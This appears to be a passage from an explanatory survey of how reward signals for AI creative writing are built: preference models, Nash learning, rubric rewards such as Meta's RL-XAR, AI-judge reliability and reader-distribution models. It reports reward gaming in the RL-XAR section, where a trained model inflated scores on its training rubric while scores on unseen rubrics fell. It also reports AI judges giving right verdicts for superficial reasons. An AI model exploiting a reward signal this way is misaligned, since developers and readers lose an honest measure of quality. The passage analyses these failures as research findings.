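Graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", recover some of the strength of preference. If slightly better counts as 1 and much better as 3, the 60% who mildly prefer story A contribute 0.6 and the 40% who strongly prefer B contribute 1.2, so B comes out ahead. Meta used graded answers for its Llama 2 models in 2023, training the reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of two responses when annotators had marked one as much better. But someone still has to choose the numbers 1 and 3, and one reader's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so grading brings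 back part of the problem that comparisons were supposed to remove.

### Learning preferences without scores

A general preference model takes a prompt and two stories and returns the probability that readers prefer the first, without scoring either story separately. It can therefore represent the three readers' circular preferences exactly, giving A a 67% chance of beating B, B the same chance of beating C, and C the same chance of beating A.

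Without scores, developers need another goal for training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual one, which comes from game theory. Two policies each write a story for the same prompt, and each tries to write the one that readers prefer. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states the aim as finding the policy that does best against its strongest possible rival:

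π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. For the three stories in a circle, the best policy writes each of them a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. A rival that always writes A wins two-thirds of the time against B, a third of the time against C, and half the time against A, which averages 50%, and no other rival does better.

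Readers are guaranteed to prefer the policy's stories to any rival's at least half the time, but only if the preference model predicts readers correctly. The stories may still be bad, because the guarantee is only relative to rivals. In practice developers also penalise both policies for moving away from the starting model, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does for image generators, and this changes the equilibrium.

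The choice of goal can change which story wins. In the example where B, the compromise, had the highest Bradley–Terry score, a Nash policy without a penalty would always write A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. The method also can't account for how strong preferences are, since a 60 to 40 split counts as 60% whether the minority is indifferent or appalled.

Comparisons between policies can form a circle even when every draft has a definite place on one scale. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three policies that each produce three drafts equally often. The first writes drafts of quality 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

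Such circles make training harder because a policy that only learns to beat its latest opponent may switch from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) are among several proposals for training methods that settle on a stable policy.

Results so far are encouraging but come mostly from general questions. In 2024 Yue Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by having it compete against earlier versions of itself. On a standard test that corrects for answer length, an AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 28.5% of the time, up from about 17% before training. The same year, Yifan Zhang and colleagues built a general preference model that handled artificial data with circular preferences well, while Bradley–Terry models did little better than guessing.

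So far there is less reason to expect a gain for stories. Reading both stories together brought no gain on LitBench, but vote totals always put stories in a single order, so that test could not have shown an advantage from representing circular preferences, in which readers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A fair test would need readers to compare the same three stories in all three pairs.

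## Can a rubric state what an expert sees?

A comparison records which story a reader preferred but not why. To make a rubric, someone writes down what makes a story good, and an AI judge then checks each draft against the list.

### From criteria to a reward

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues at Meta describe a typical rubric. It has four to six criteria, each with a short description and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An AI judge gives the draft 0 to 10 on one criterion at a time, and a program then computes the weighted mean:

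score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the draft's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The table applies a made-up rubric with three criteria to two stories.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.4 | 9 | 6 |
| Plot | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Ending | 0.3 | 6 | 7 |
| Weighted mean | | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The drafts tie, but anyone who reads the separate scores can see that draft A needs a better plot. A developer can also read the criteria and object to one, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a trained reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends rubrics partly because preference-based methods rely on opaque rewards.

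Training uses only the total, so the policy doesn't benefit from the separate scores. Motwani and colleagues point out that once several verdicts are combined into one number, it is hard to tell which quality earned the reward.

Rubrics have worked well where experts can say what a good answer contains. In Scale AI's own account of *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained with rubrics scored 0.319 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while one trained on a single overall rating scored 0.249. In the version that did best, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one number, without a fixed formula for combining them. Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue that realistic instructions also need criteria written by experts, because scripts can check only narrow, superficial requirements. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so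 they have an interest in that conclusion.

A language model can draft the rubric so that experts don't have to. It can work from an expert's scores, as in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, or from expert prose, as in Meta's method, described below.

### Merits that depend on one another

A weighted mean assumes that merit divides into parts that someone can state, and that a gain in one part is worth the same regardless of the others. With the weights above, one more point for voice always adds 0.4 to the total, whether the piece is a farce or an elegy.

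Suppose readers prefer a plain account of a massacre to an ornate one, but an ornate account of a village feud to a plain one. A rubric with "plain style" as a criterion adds the same amount to the scores of both plain accounts. If it ranks the plain account of the massacre above the ornate one, it must do the same for the feud, so no choice of weights can match the readers' preferences. Sibley's example of regular metre, which helps one poem and deadens another, has the same structure.

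A criterion such as "the style suits the subject" would remove the contradiction, but the judge would then have to recognise when a style suits a subject, which is most of what the rubric was supposed to explain. Unlike criteria that describe a feature anyone can find, this one only tells a reader with good judgement what to consider.

Adding scores also lets a strength make up for any fault. Designers who don't want this multiply scores instead. Meta's team multiplied the weighted mean by a penalty for length. If the target is 300 words, a draft keeps its full score between 264 and 345 words and loses all of it at about 405, however good the prose.

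Motwani and colleagues trained small models to write stories, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion rose steadily for 200 steps of training, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. This shows that raising one criterion's score is not a safe way to improve the whole story. It doesn't prove that the worth of a good plot depends on the rest of the story, since the other qualities may simply have got worse.

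When the model was trained on the entire rubric from the start, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the untrained model's stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The researchers' method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds one criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria, each earlier one counts for 12.5%.

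The method also replaces scores with comparisons. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original model compares every draft with the other seven in its group, and the draft's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The table separates the effects of the two changes. GPT-5.2 judged the stories.

| Training method | Stories that beat the untrained model's | Gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
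| Whole rubric at once, scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric at once, comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added in stages, scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added in stages, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons made most of the difference for stories, and adding criteria in stages made most of the difference for medical advice. The researchers say this is because it is easy for a judge to score whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but hard to give a plot an absolute score. The order of the criteria mattered less than one might expect from a curriculum. Three other random orderings won between 73.9% and 81.0% of the time.

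The new method also preserved more variety. The policy kept 93% of its original entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, compared with 73% when trained on the whole rubric with scores. Three professional annotators agreed unanimously on 70.8% of their comparisons between trained and untrained stories, so the preference for the trained model was more than a slight tendency in inconsistent judgments.

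Adding up scores on separate criteria can miss an improvement. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's in 59.2% of comparisons. When the same judge scored the writing with a rubric, it gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the untrained model 40.8. The 0.8-point difference is small, but the trained model should have scored higher if the rubric measured what the judge preferred.

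### When the model outscores the expert

Meta's team began with a test of AI judges. They took published computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged which version was better, and chose the AI section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a preference for whichever version came first can't explain the result.

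They then had GPT-5.6 explain how to write a rubric for each missing section. The AI section beat the published one every time when judged by these rubrics.

The rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results from the paper that the section should convey. A section that mentioned a little of everything therefore scored well, while the published sections lost points for omitting details that their authors had deliberately left for later. A policy trained on these rubrics would learn to summarize the whole paper in every introduction.

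The team's remedy is called RL-XAR, short for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It has four steps:

1. Collect passages by experts and have the current model write a competing version of each.
2. Rewrite the instructions for drafting rubrics until the experts' passages score higher than the model's.
3. Train the model on the resulting rubrics.
4. Repeat until no rewriting can find a gap between the experts and the model.

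The team tried the second step on 32 sections from eight papers and checked the results on 20 sections from five others. Another model, Kimi K2.6, rewrote the instructions seven times. Each time it saw the scores, the names and weights of the criteria, and the judge's one-line reasons, but not the sections. On the five papers kept for checking, the experts' sections first came out ahead in the fourth round. Over the trial, their average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the average for Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so the change came mostly from lower scores for the model.

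The final instructions reward leaving things out. They give 35% to 40% of the weight to keeping to the section's purpose, and the rest to selecting the right material, avoiding padding, and being precise about the few things the section needs. A related-work section that mentions the authors' own method, or an abstract that gives exact results, can score at most 5 on the main criterion.

Much of this is good advice that the original rubrics lacked, but it is stricter than expert practice. The abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL* gives its human win rate to one decimal place, and many readers of a scientific paper want such figures at the start.

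### Training on the learned rubric

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model judged the drafts during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final results. The table shows average scores on the rubrics from three rounds, rescaled so the published sections always score 10.

| Writer | Round-one rubrics | Round-two rubrics | Round-three rubrics |
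|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds of training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, the model scored higher than the published authors on the rubrics it had trained on. On the round-two rubrics, which it had not trained on, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0 after. A low score was likely because the team had designed those rubrics to find this model's faults, but the drop means that training must have introduced the faults. This is over-optimisation of a written rubric instead of a reward model.

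A second round of training repaired the damage. The round-three rubrics are the fairest test of the final model because it never trained on them. It scored 9.6 on them, level with Claude Opus 5.5 and up from 8.4 before training, which is a large gain for a model of this size.

The round-two column also shows how narrow a learned rubric can be. The round-two rubrics exposed what was wrong with one trained version of Qwen, but seven of the nine untrained models the team tested scored above the published authors on them, which is the error the method was meant to correct.

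For fiction, the model read about 2,500 words of an out-of-copyright novel, stopping mid-scene, and wrote the next 300. The test novels were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. One round of training raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the novelist's own continuation scores 10. Claude Opus 5 came next with 6.8. However, the team measured this gain with the same learned story rubrics they had used for training. In the paper-writing experiment, the score on the training rubrics had risen to 11.0 while the score on unfamiliar rubrics collapsed, so 8.2 probably overstates the improvement.

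The method helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where Qwen's score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. The researchers attribute this partly to the judge used in training, which was too weak to detect what distinguished the best articles.

They also counted features of the fiction that a short program can measure, including these three.

| | Novelists | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Qwen trained with a style check |
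|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Before training, Qwen's sentences were shorter than the novelists'. Afterwards they were much longer, and its paragraphs were longer too. Although training nearly tripled the rubric score, it moved the prose slightly further from the novelists' style on average across 12 such features.

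The style check in the last column compares each feature with the novelist's own continuation. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the novelist's figure and loses marks steadily beyond that. The program multiplies the rubric score by the average of these marks. Adding the check brought the prose much closer to the novelists', but the rubric score was 8.2 with or without it. The judge apparently rated prose that averages 20 words a sentence as highly as prose that averages 27, a difference many readers would notice within a page.

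Human readers made only 38 comparisons. The researchers compared sections that the trained and untrained Qwen models had written for the researchers' own papers, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's sections by 16 to 2. For stories, the result was 19 to 1 in the trained model's favor. The untrained model had often ignored the novelist's style and relied on weak similes, such as comparing the air over a table to a warm cloth.

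Margins this wide are unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges had designed the method and knew what it was supposed to improve, so they might have recognised its effects and favoured them. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, not with the published authors or with stronger models. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed when announcing the work in September that they had "solved the AI slop problem". It also reports that nobody outside Meta had yet tested the work. The comparisons support the more modest claim that training on learned rubrics made a mid-sized model write noticeably better in its developers' judgment.

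### Quality or provenance?

RL-XAR assumes that the human passage in each pair is better. The label therefore records who wrote the passage, and it reflects quality only through the choice of experts. The team told Kimi to find "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but Kimi's target was to widen the gap between human and AI scores. A rubric that penalised some harmless habit of AI prose would widen that gap just as well.

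This is a real risk, because it is much easier to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text than to judge how good it is. The reward model trained on professional edits was almost always right when comparing human writing with AI writing, but far less reliable when people had written both texts. RL-XAR has some protection, since Kimi never saw the passages and couldn't easily pick up on a favourite word or punctuation mark. But its final instructions explicitly require the rubric to separate excellent human writing from competent AI writing.

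The team tested the premise by sorting human-written papers into three groups by quality. The learned rubrics put the best-written papers 1.39 points ahead of GPT-5.6, the middle group 0.95 ahead and the worst-written 0.37 ahead. A rubric that detected only whether a person or a model wrote a paper should have given all three groups about the same lead.

That is good evidence that the rubrics measure more than provenance. But Muse Spark both wrote the rubrics in the trial and rated the papers' quality, so the result partly shows that one model's two ways of assessing papers agree. It also chose the expert papers used to develop the rubrics, taking the 13 it rated highest out of 400. Relying on an AI judge to find the best human writing seems odd in a project that began by showing that AI judges misjudge it.

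The novels have better credentials, since prize committees chose their authors. But they are old, and a rubric that favours them over a modern chatbot's writing may partly favour the prose of a century ago. That preference is defensible in this task, because a continuation should match the novel's period, but it would be a fault in a model that people ask for new stories.

Labelling the human text as better also becomes less reliable as models improve. Trained readers preferred human writing to prompted models' imitations of famous authors, but they preferred fine-tuned models' imitations to the human writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal. Readers chose the human text 82.7% of the time when the alternative came from a prompted model, but chose the AI text 62% of the time when it came from a fine-tuned one.

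Meta's researchers compare their method to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to distinguish real examples from fakes while another learns to produce fakes that pass as real. Training ends when the fakes are indistinguishable from the real examples. Reaching that point would be a great achievement for AI writing, but the researchers hope for "superhuman" writing, which is a different goal. A score of 11.3 doesn't show that Qwen writes better introductions than the published authors, because the rubric was built on the assumption that those authors write better than the model.

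In a stricter test, experts would rank pairs of passages that were either both written by humans or both written by AI, and the researchers would check how often the learned rubric agreed. A rubric that only distinguished AI prose from human prose would do little better than chance on both kinds of pair.

### Does the judge follow the rubric?

The same rubric can produce different scores depending on who applies it. Meta's team gave four AI judges the same learned story rubrics and had them compare novelists' continuations with Muse Spark's. On average, GPT-5.6 put the novelists 4.5 points ahead, Muse Spark itself put them 2.8 ahead, and the large Qwen model put them 2.2 ahead. Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest judge, put Muse Spark ahead by 0.8. It had the full rubrics and still got the order wrong, so the other judges must have relied on some understanding that the rubrics don't contain.

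Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether an LLM judge's verdict depends on the text it is judging. They collected verdicts from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on whether answers to medical and research questions met particular criteria. Then they trained a second program to predict each verdict from the wording of the criterion alone. Its predictions were better than chance and scored above 0.8 out of 1 on some measures.

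One innocent explanation is that some criteria are hard to meet. Anyone could guess, for example, that most answers fail a criterion that demands the exact starting dose of a second-line drug. The researchers therefore ran two further experiments. In the first, they kept the criterion the same and gave the judge one answer written to meet it and one written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 cases. In the second, they kept the answer the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

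Another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria. The researchers checked them, but some may not have been true opposites. The judge was also old and weak by the standards of 2026. The figures are weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 would fail, but developers can run the same experiment on any judge before training with it.

Wording that makes a judge generous or harsh does little harm in training, because it raises or lowers the scores of all the drafts in a group together. A judge that doesn't respond to changes in the draft does more damage, because it gives good and bad drafts the same score.

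A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators. They had GPT-5 break each annotator's explanation into separate points, usually three to seven, and asked the judge for its five main reasons. A third model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. The judge's score is the share of the human reasons that its own reasons matched.

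In one example, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that the annotators preferred. The annotators gave four reasons, including that the losing advertisements were too long and never named the game. o3 counted the characters, noted the missing name and recovered three of the four reasons. o3-mini recovered none of them and instead praised the winner's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking whether the heading was true.

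The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the reasons the human annotators gave. The researchers call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is hiding its aims, but o3-mini's answer looks like an ordinary shortcut. The 40% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two annotators give the same reasons, since two critics can admire a story for different things and both be right.

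A separate test used 207 pairs of creative texts and ranked the models in much the same order, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first. The team had started with 350 pairs and dropped those the annotators disagreed on, so the test leaves out the hardest cases in fiction.

Wang and colleagues also trained judges on reasons. The judge earns nothing for a wrong verdict. For a right one, its reward depends on how many human reasons it finds and how early it lists them:

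reward for reasons = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

Precision here is the share of the reasons listed so far that match a human one. If there are four human reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it gets (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. Training on verdicts alone had made judges' reasons less like the annotators'. Training with the combined reward raised the share of human reasons recovered from 25% to 37%, and a policy trained with the new judge did 7% better on a test of creative writing. This method is more direct than having a model invent explanations for screenwriters' choices, because the people who made the judgements supplied the reasons, but it still can't capture what they saw and didn't mention.

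### What one model can tell another

Some qualities may be impossible to put into words that a judge can use. Spangher and colleagues tested this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* for 1,270 criteria people might use to judge jokes, fiction, peer reviews, news pages and other texts.

In one test, a language model receives a description of a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels a set of texts by whether they meet it. A second model sees the texts and labels but not the description, and writes down its best guess at the rule the first model used. The first model then applies that rule to new texts. If the resulting labels match the ones it gives the same texts using the original description, the written rule has captured the concept.

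The researchers repeated this with 14 models of different sizes, searching each time for the wording that worked best, and plotted success against the models' general ability. For comparison, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Result | Criteria | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models already convey it about as well as a simple rule | 321 | A joke's set-up and punchline |
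| Success is still rising with ability | 884 | Coherence of an invented world |
| Success levels off below that of a simple rule | 65 | Comic voice, a community's in-jokes |

The rules of an invented world are in the text, though sometimes scattered over many chapters. If magic takes a year off the hero's life in chapter two but has no effect on it in chapter nine, a model that can keep track of the whole text will detect the inconsistency and can describe the rule the author broke. Comic voice depends more on who is speaking, to whom, and what they both know. The same sentence can be self-mockery from one writer and an insult from another. Walton's point about categories applies here too, because part of what makes the joke work is outside the text.

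The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Criteria about identity and social groups were more common among the 65 than elsewhere, but they made up only 23% of them. The curves for the 884 rising criteria may still level off. The ceiling on the 65 looks firmer, because GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, did not match a simple rule on any of them.

Examples didn't solve the problem either. Adding two positive and two negative examples to the description barely helped, and giving the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 made no difference for the 65. Sibley thought people learn to use aesthetic words by being shown examples, and one might expect a model to learn comic voice the same way. The game may be part of the reason it didn't, since the second model always has to turn what it has learned into a written rule. Letting it write its own prompt with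 examples included made the results worse.

The game measures whether two models share a rule, not whether the rule is right. If the first model labelled every long story as coherent, the second would easily pick up the pattern, and the game would count coherence as conveyed. Where human labels existed, success in the game usually went with more accurate labels, but nobody has checked this for most of the criteria.

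People have less trouble with the 65. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or well on 28. In one study, annotators identifying the targets of dark jokes reached a kappa of 0.72. In another, coders marking parody in television scenes reached 0.82 on a similar statistic. The researchers connect this with what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a community. Two people who grew up with the same television programmes can recognise a parody without either having to explain it.

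The human studies measured an easier task, however, because annotators only had to give the same label, whereas the models had to pass on the rule behind it. The studies show that people can share a reliable judgement of parody that models can't yet convey to one another in words, which is a reason to keep human readers involved when a policy learns to write comedy. They don't show that people could write a rubric for parody. People also don't agree on every hard concept. Annotators who judged the originality of a joke's premise reached a kappa of only 0.19.

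The opposite mismatch is more common. Among the criteria that models could already convey or were getting better at conveying, 679 had studies of human agreement, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them, including how funny a text is. Two models can apply the same rule for humor and agree on the score for every joke, even though readers find different jokes funny.

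## Can a reward model keep readers' disagreement?

Suppose four readers give story A scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1, and all give story B a 3. Both stories have a mean of 3, so a reward model trained on mean ratings has the same target for each. An editor who saw the individual scores would probably treat the stories differently, because two readers loved story A while all four were lukewarm about story B.

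Researchers have built several kinds of reward model that keep this information. Whether a developer should want one depends partly on the reason for asking the four readers.

### What are the raters for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They can give evidence, either of a fact or of what a community believes or likes. Or they can hold authority as representatives of the public, like a small legislature. Coyne doesn't discuss poems, but the roles have quite different implications for rating them.

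| Role | Who should rate the poem | What a split between raters means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who can imitate the designers' taste | Someone has misread that taste |
| Evidence of how good the poem is | Experienced readers of poetry | Someone is mistaken, or the poem is a borderline case |
| Evidence of what readers like | A representative sample of those readers | Readers' tastes differ, which is what the developer wanted to know |
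| Authority to decide | A random or representative group of the public | People want different things and need a fair way to settle it |

In 2022 OpenAI used raters to extend its researchers' judgement when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It described the model as aligned to its researchers' preferences, and it counted it against applicants for the rating work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hardly filtered them by agreement. Coyne classes Anthropic's approach as one that treats raters' judgements as evidence.

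Coyne's example of a question of style is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. No answer is objectively correct, and the product belongs to the company, so Coyne mostly leaves the decision to the designers. That is reasonable for a chatbot's tone but less convincing for poems, because many people think some poems really are better than others. Authority is also a poor fit for most poems, because the public has little claim to vote on how somebody's wedding poem should sound, though it might suit a poem that a city wants to carve on a memorial.

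Developers who treat ratings as evidence have to decide whether they want evidence of merit or of popularity. If they ask only which poem is better, some raters will judge merit, some will guess what most people like, and others will guess what the company wants. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why raters so often disagree.

### When is a split real?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in existing preference data by cause. Most came from vague tasks or the style of the answers, and relatively few were noise. Requests for fiction are often vague. Someone who asks for a story about grief leaves open whether it can be funny, so two careful raters can judge the same black comedy by different standards.

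Recognising a real split takes more than a few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on hate speech labels, acknowledges that when three people split 2 to 1, the one who disagrees may just have misread the post.

Small panels can also get the majority wrong. Suppose 55% of all readers prefer an elegy to a comedy. A panel of five random readers will favour the comedy 41% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so 31% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which evaluates creative writing, calls the majority vote a "fragile artifact" of the sample when agreement is near chance. It recommends describing the whole distribution of preferences.

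*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for metaphors and slogans. Reward models and AI judges predicted the average rating less well when raters disagreed about an answer or when answers were similar in quality. Noise in the averages could explain part of this, but reward models also gave clearly different scores to answers that people rated about equally.

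### Predicting the spread

The most direct way to keep the four ratings of story A is to predict what share of readers will give each score. On a five-point scale, the reward model outputs five probabilities, p₁ to p₅, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −(s₁ ln p₁ + s₂ ln p₂ + … + s₅ ln p₅)

Here s₁ is the share of readers who gave the story a 1, and so on. For story A, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a 50% chance to a 1 and a 50% chance to a 5. For story B, it is lowest when the model assigns a 100% chance to a 3.

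Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count result, tried both this kind of model and a simpler one that predicts only a mean and a variance. The simpler model treats readers' opinions of each story as a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. If readers only compare stories, the chance that story A beats story B is:

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. When the means are equal, the chance is 50% whatever the standard deviations, so comparing A with B directly can't show which one divides readers.

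Comparisons with other stories help a little. If every reader would give story C a 4, then under this formula C beats story B every time but story A only 69% of the time, which suggests that A has the wider spread. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show at most that one story's spread is wider than another's, not how wide either is.

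Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two coarse labels for each text, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Call the bars t₁ and t₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that have the same shares below them as the shares of readers for whom the text clears each bar. Then:

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = t₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the bars are at 2 and 4. If 84% of readers put a story above the low bar and 16% put it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 3. If the shares are instead 69% and 31%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. The labels fix the scale because the bars stay in the same place for every story.

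The formula fails for story A. Half its readers put it above both bars and half put it below both, so z₁ and z₂ are equal and the formula gives an infinite standard deviation. A bell curve with the story's actual mean of 3 and standard deviation of 2 would also fit badly, because it predicts that 38% of readers would score the story between 2 and 4, and none did. Bell curves suit stories that readers like to varying degrees, but not stories that readers either love or hate.

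The tests covered four datasets of general chatbot answers and no literature. In one case, adding the labels raised a small reward model's accuracy from 73.2% to 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On a test of agreement with people's preferences, the same model scored 58.2%, slightly below an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The labels came from AI models, so the predicted spread may partly reflect uncertainty about what an AI judge would say rather than disagreement between readers.

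*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its model starts from a random number and, guided by the text, removes noise step by step until it reaches a plausible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 ratings, a bit like consulting 32 imaginary readers. For a five-point scale, five probabilities would represent the distribution with less computation, but the diffusion method also works for continuous scores and for many qualities at once.

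The team checked the predictions against chatbot answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. About 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings. The model predicted separate clusters of ratings for 63% of these divisive answers, but also for 38% of the answers whose human ratings were within a point of each other. It evidently has some ability to identify divisive answers, but a developer who relied on it would get many false alarms. None of this data was literary either.

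### A set of weights for each reader

A distribution shows that half the readers will love story A but not which half. Personalised reward models try to predict each reader's score, usually from a few components that all readers share:

r_n(x, y) = w_n1 · v₁(x, y) + w_n2 · v₂(x, y) + … + w_nK · v_K(x, y)

The components v₁ to v_K are scores for qualities of the text, and the weights w_n1 to w_nK are how much reader n cares about each quality. Suppose story A scores 5 for experiment and 1 for ease of reading, while story B scores 3 for both. A reader who cares only about experiment will give A a 5 and B a 3, and one who cares only about ease will give A a 1 and B a 3. These predictions match the ratings of all four readers.

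Once the components exist, a new reader needs only a few weights of their own, but each person provides very little data for estimating them. *LoRe* (2025) tested such a method on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations, with fewer than four training examples per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also used a set of Reddit summaries for which 40 people had each made about 3,750 comparisons, but few readers of short stories would make that many. For comparison, *PEBS* (2026) reports that a single reward model for everyone correctly predicted 64% of the choices of PRISM users who were not in its training data. The remaining 36% reflects both differences in taste and inconsistency that no set of weights could predict.

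It also helps if different people judge the same texts. If one reader rates only ghost stories and another rates only comedies, a difference in their scores could come from the readers or from the stories. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that its method could not use PRISM's original data directly because different users didn't share the same prompts.

This problem affects the best literary evidence. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and plot synopses and the preferences of 101 readers, including critics, students and crowd workers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer. Then they grouped the readers by which features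 mattered most in each reader's model.

The choices of one group, mainly general readers, depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while those of the other, mostly critics and professional writers, depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional movement. Literature students were in both groups. The researchers had not given the grouping program any information about who was an expert, so they took the result as evidence of two real kinds of reader.

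That may be right, but the general readers and the experts also judged different texts. Most of the general readers were business students who judged film synopses by average writers and a small AI model. One set of experts judged stories from *The New Yorker* alongside AI imitations. If sentence length varies a lot in one collection and hardly at all in another, it will matter more in models of the first collection's readers, whatever their taste. The experiment in which trained and general readers judged imitations of the same famous authors is firmer evidence that the two groups differ.

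Marco and colleagues also found that a method that lets features interact predicted choices better than a weighted sum. So the formula above, like a rubric's weighted mean, is probably too simple for literature.

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted readers' tastes and then generated stories to suit them. They trained 16 versions of a small model, each to raise one score for stories. They then used pairwise choices to estimate how much weight a reader gave each score, and blended the 16 models using those weights. After 100 choices, readers preferred the personalised blend to one that weighted the models equally in 64.3% of comparisons, excluding ties.

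Those readers were AI models playing characters with different preferences. The method did better for summaries of X-ray reports (91.7%) and for image captions (77.1%) than for stories. The test with real people was only a small demonstration. To compare 100 pairs of thousand-word stories, real readers would also have to read 200,000 words, about as much as two novels.

### Juries and the worst-off group

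A developer who has a reward model for each group of readers can try to protect the group that the policy serves worst:

maximise, over policies π, the lowest value across groups g of the average of r_g(x, y)

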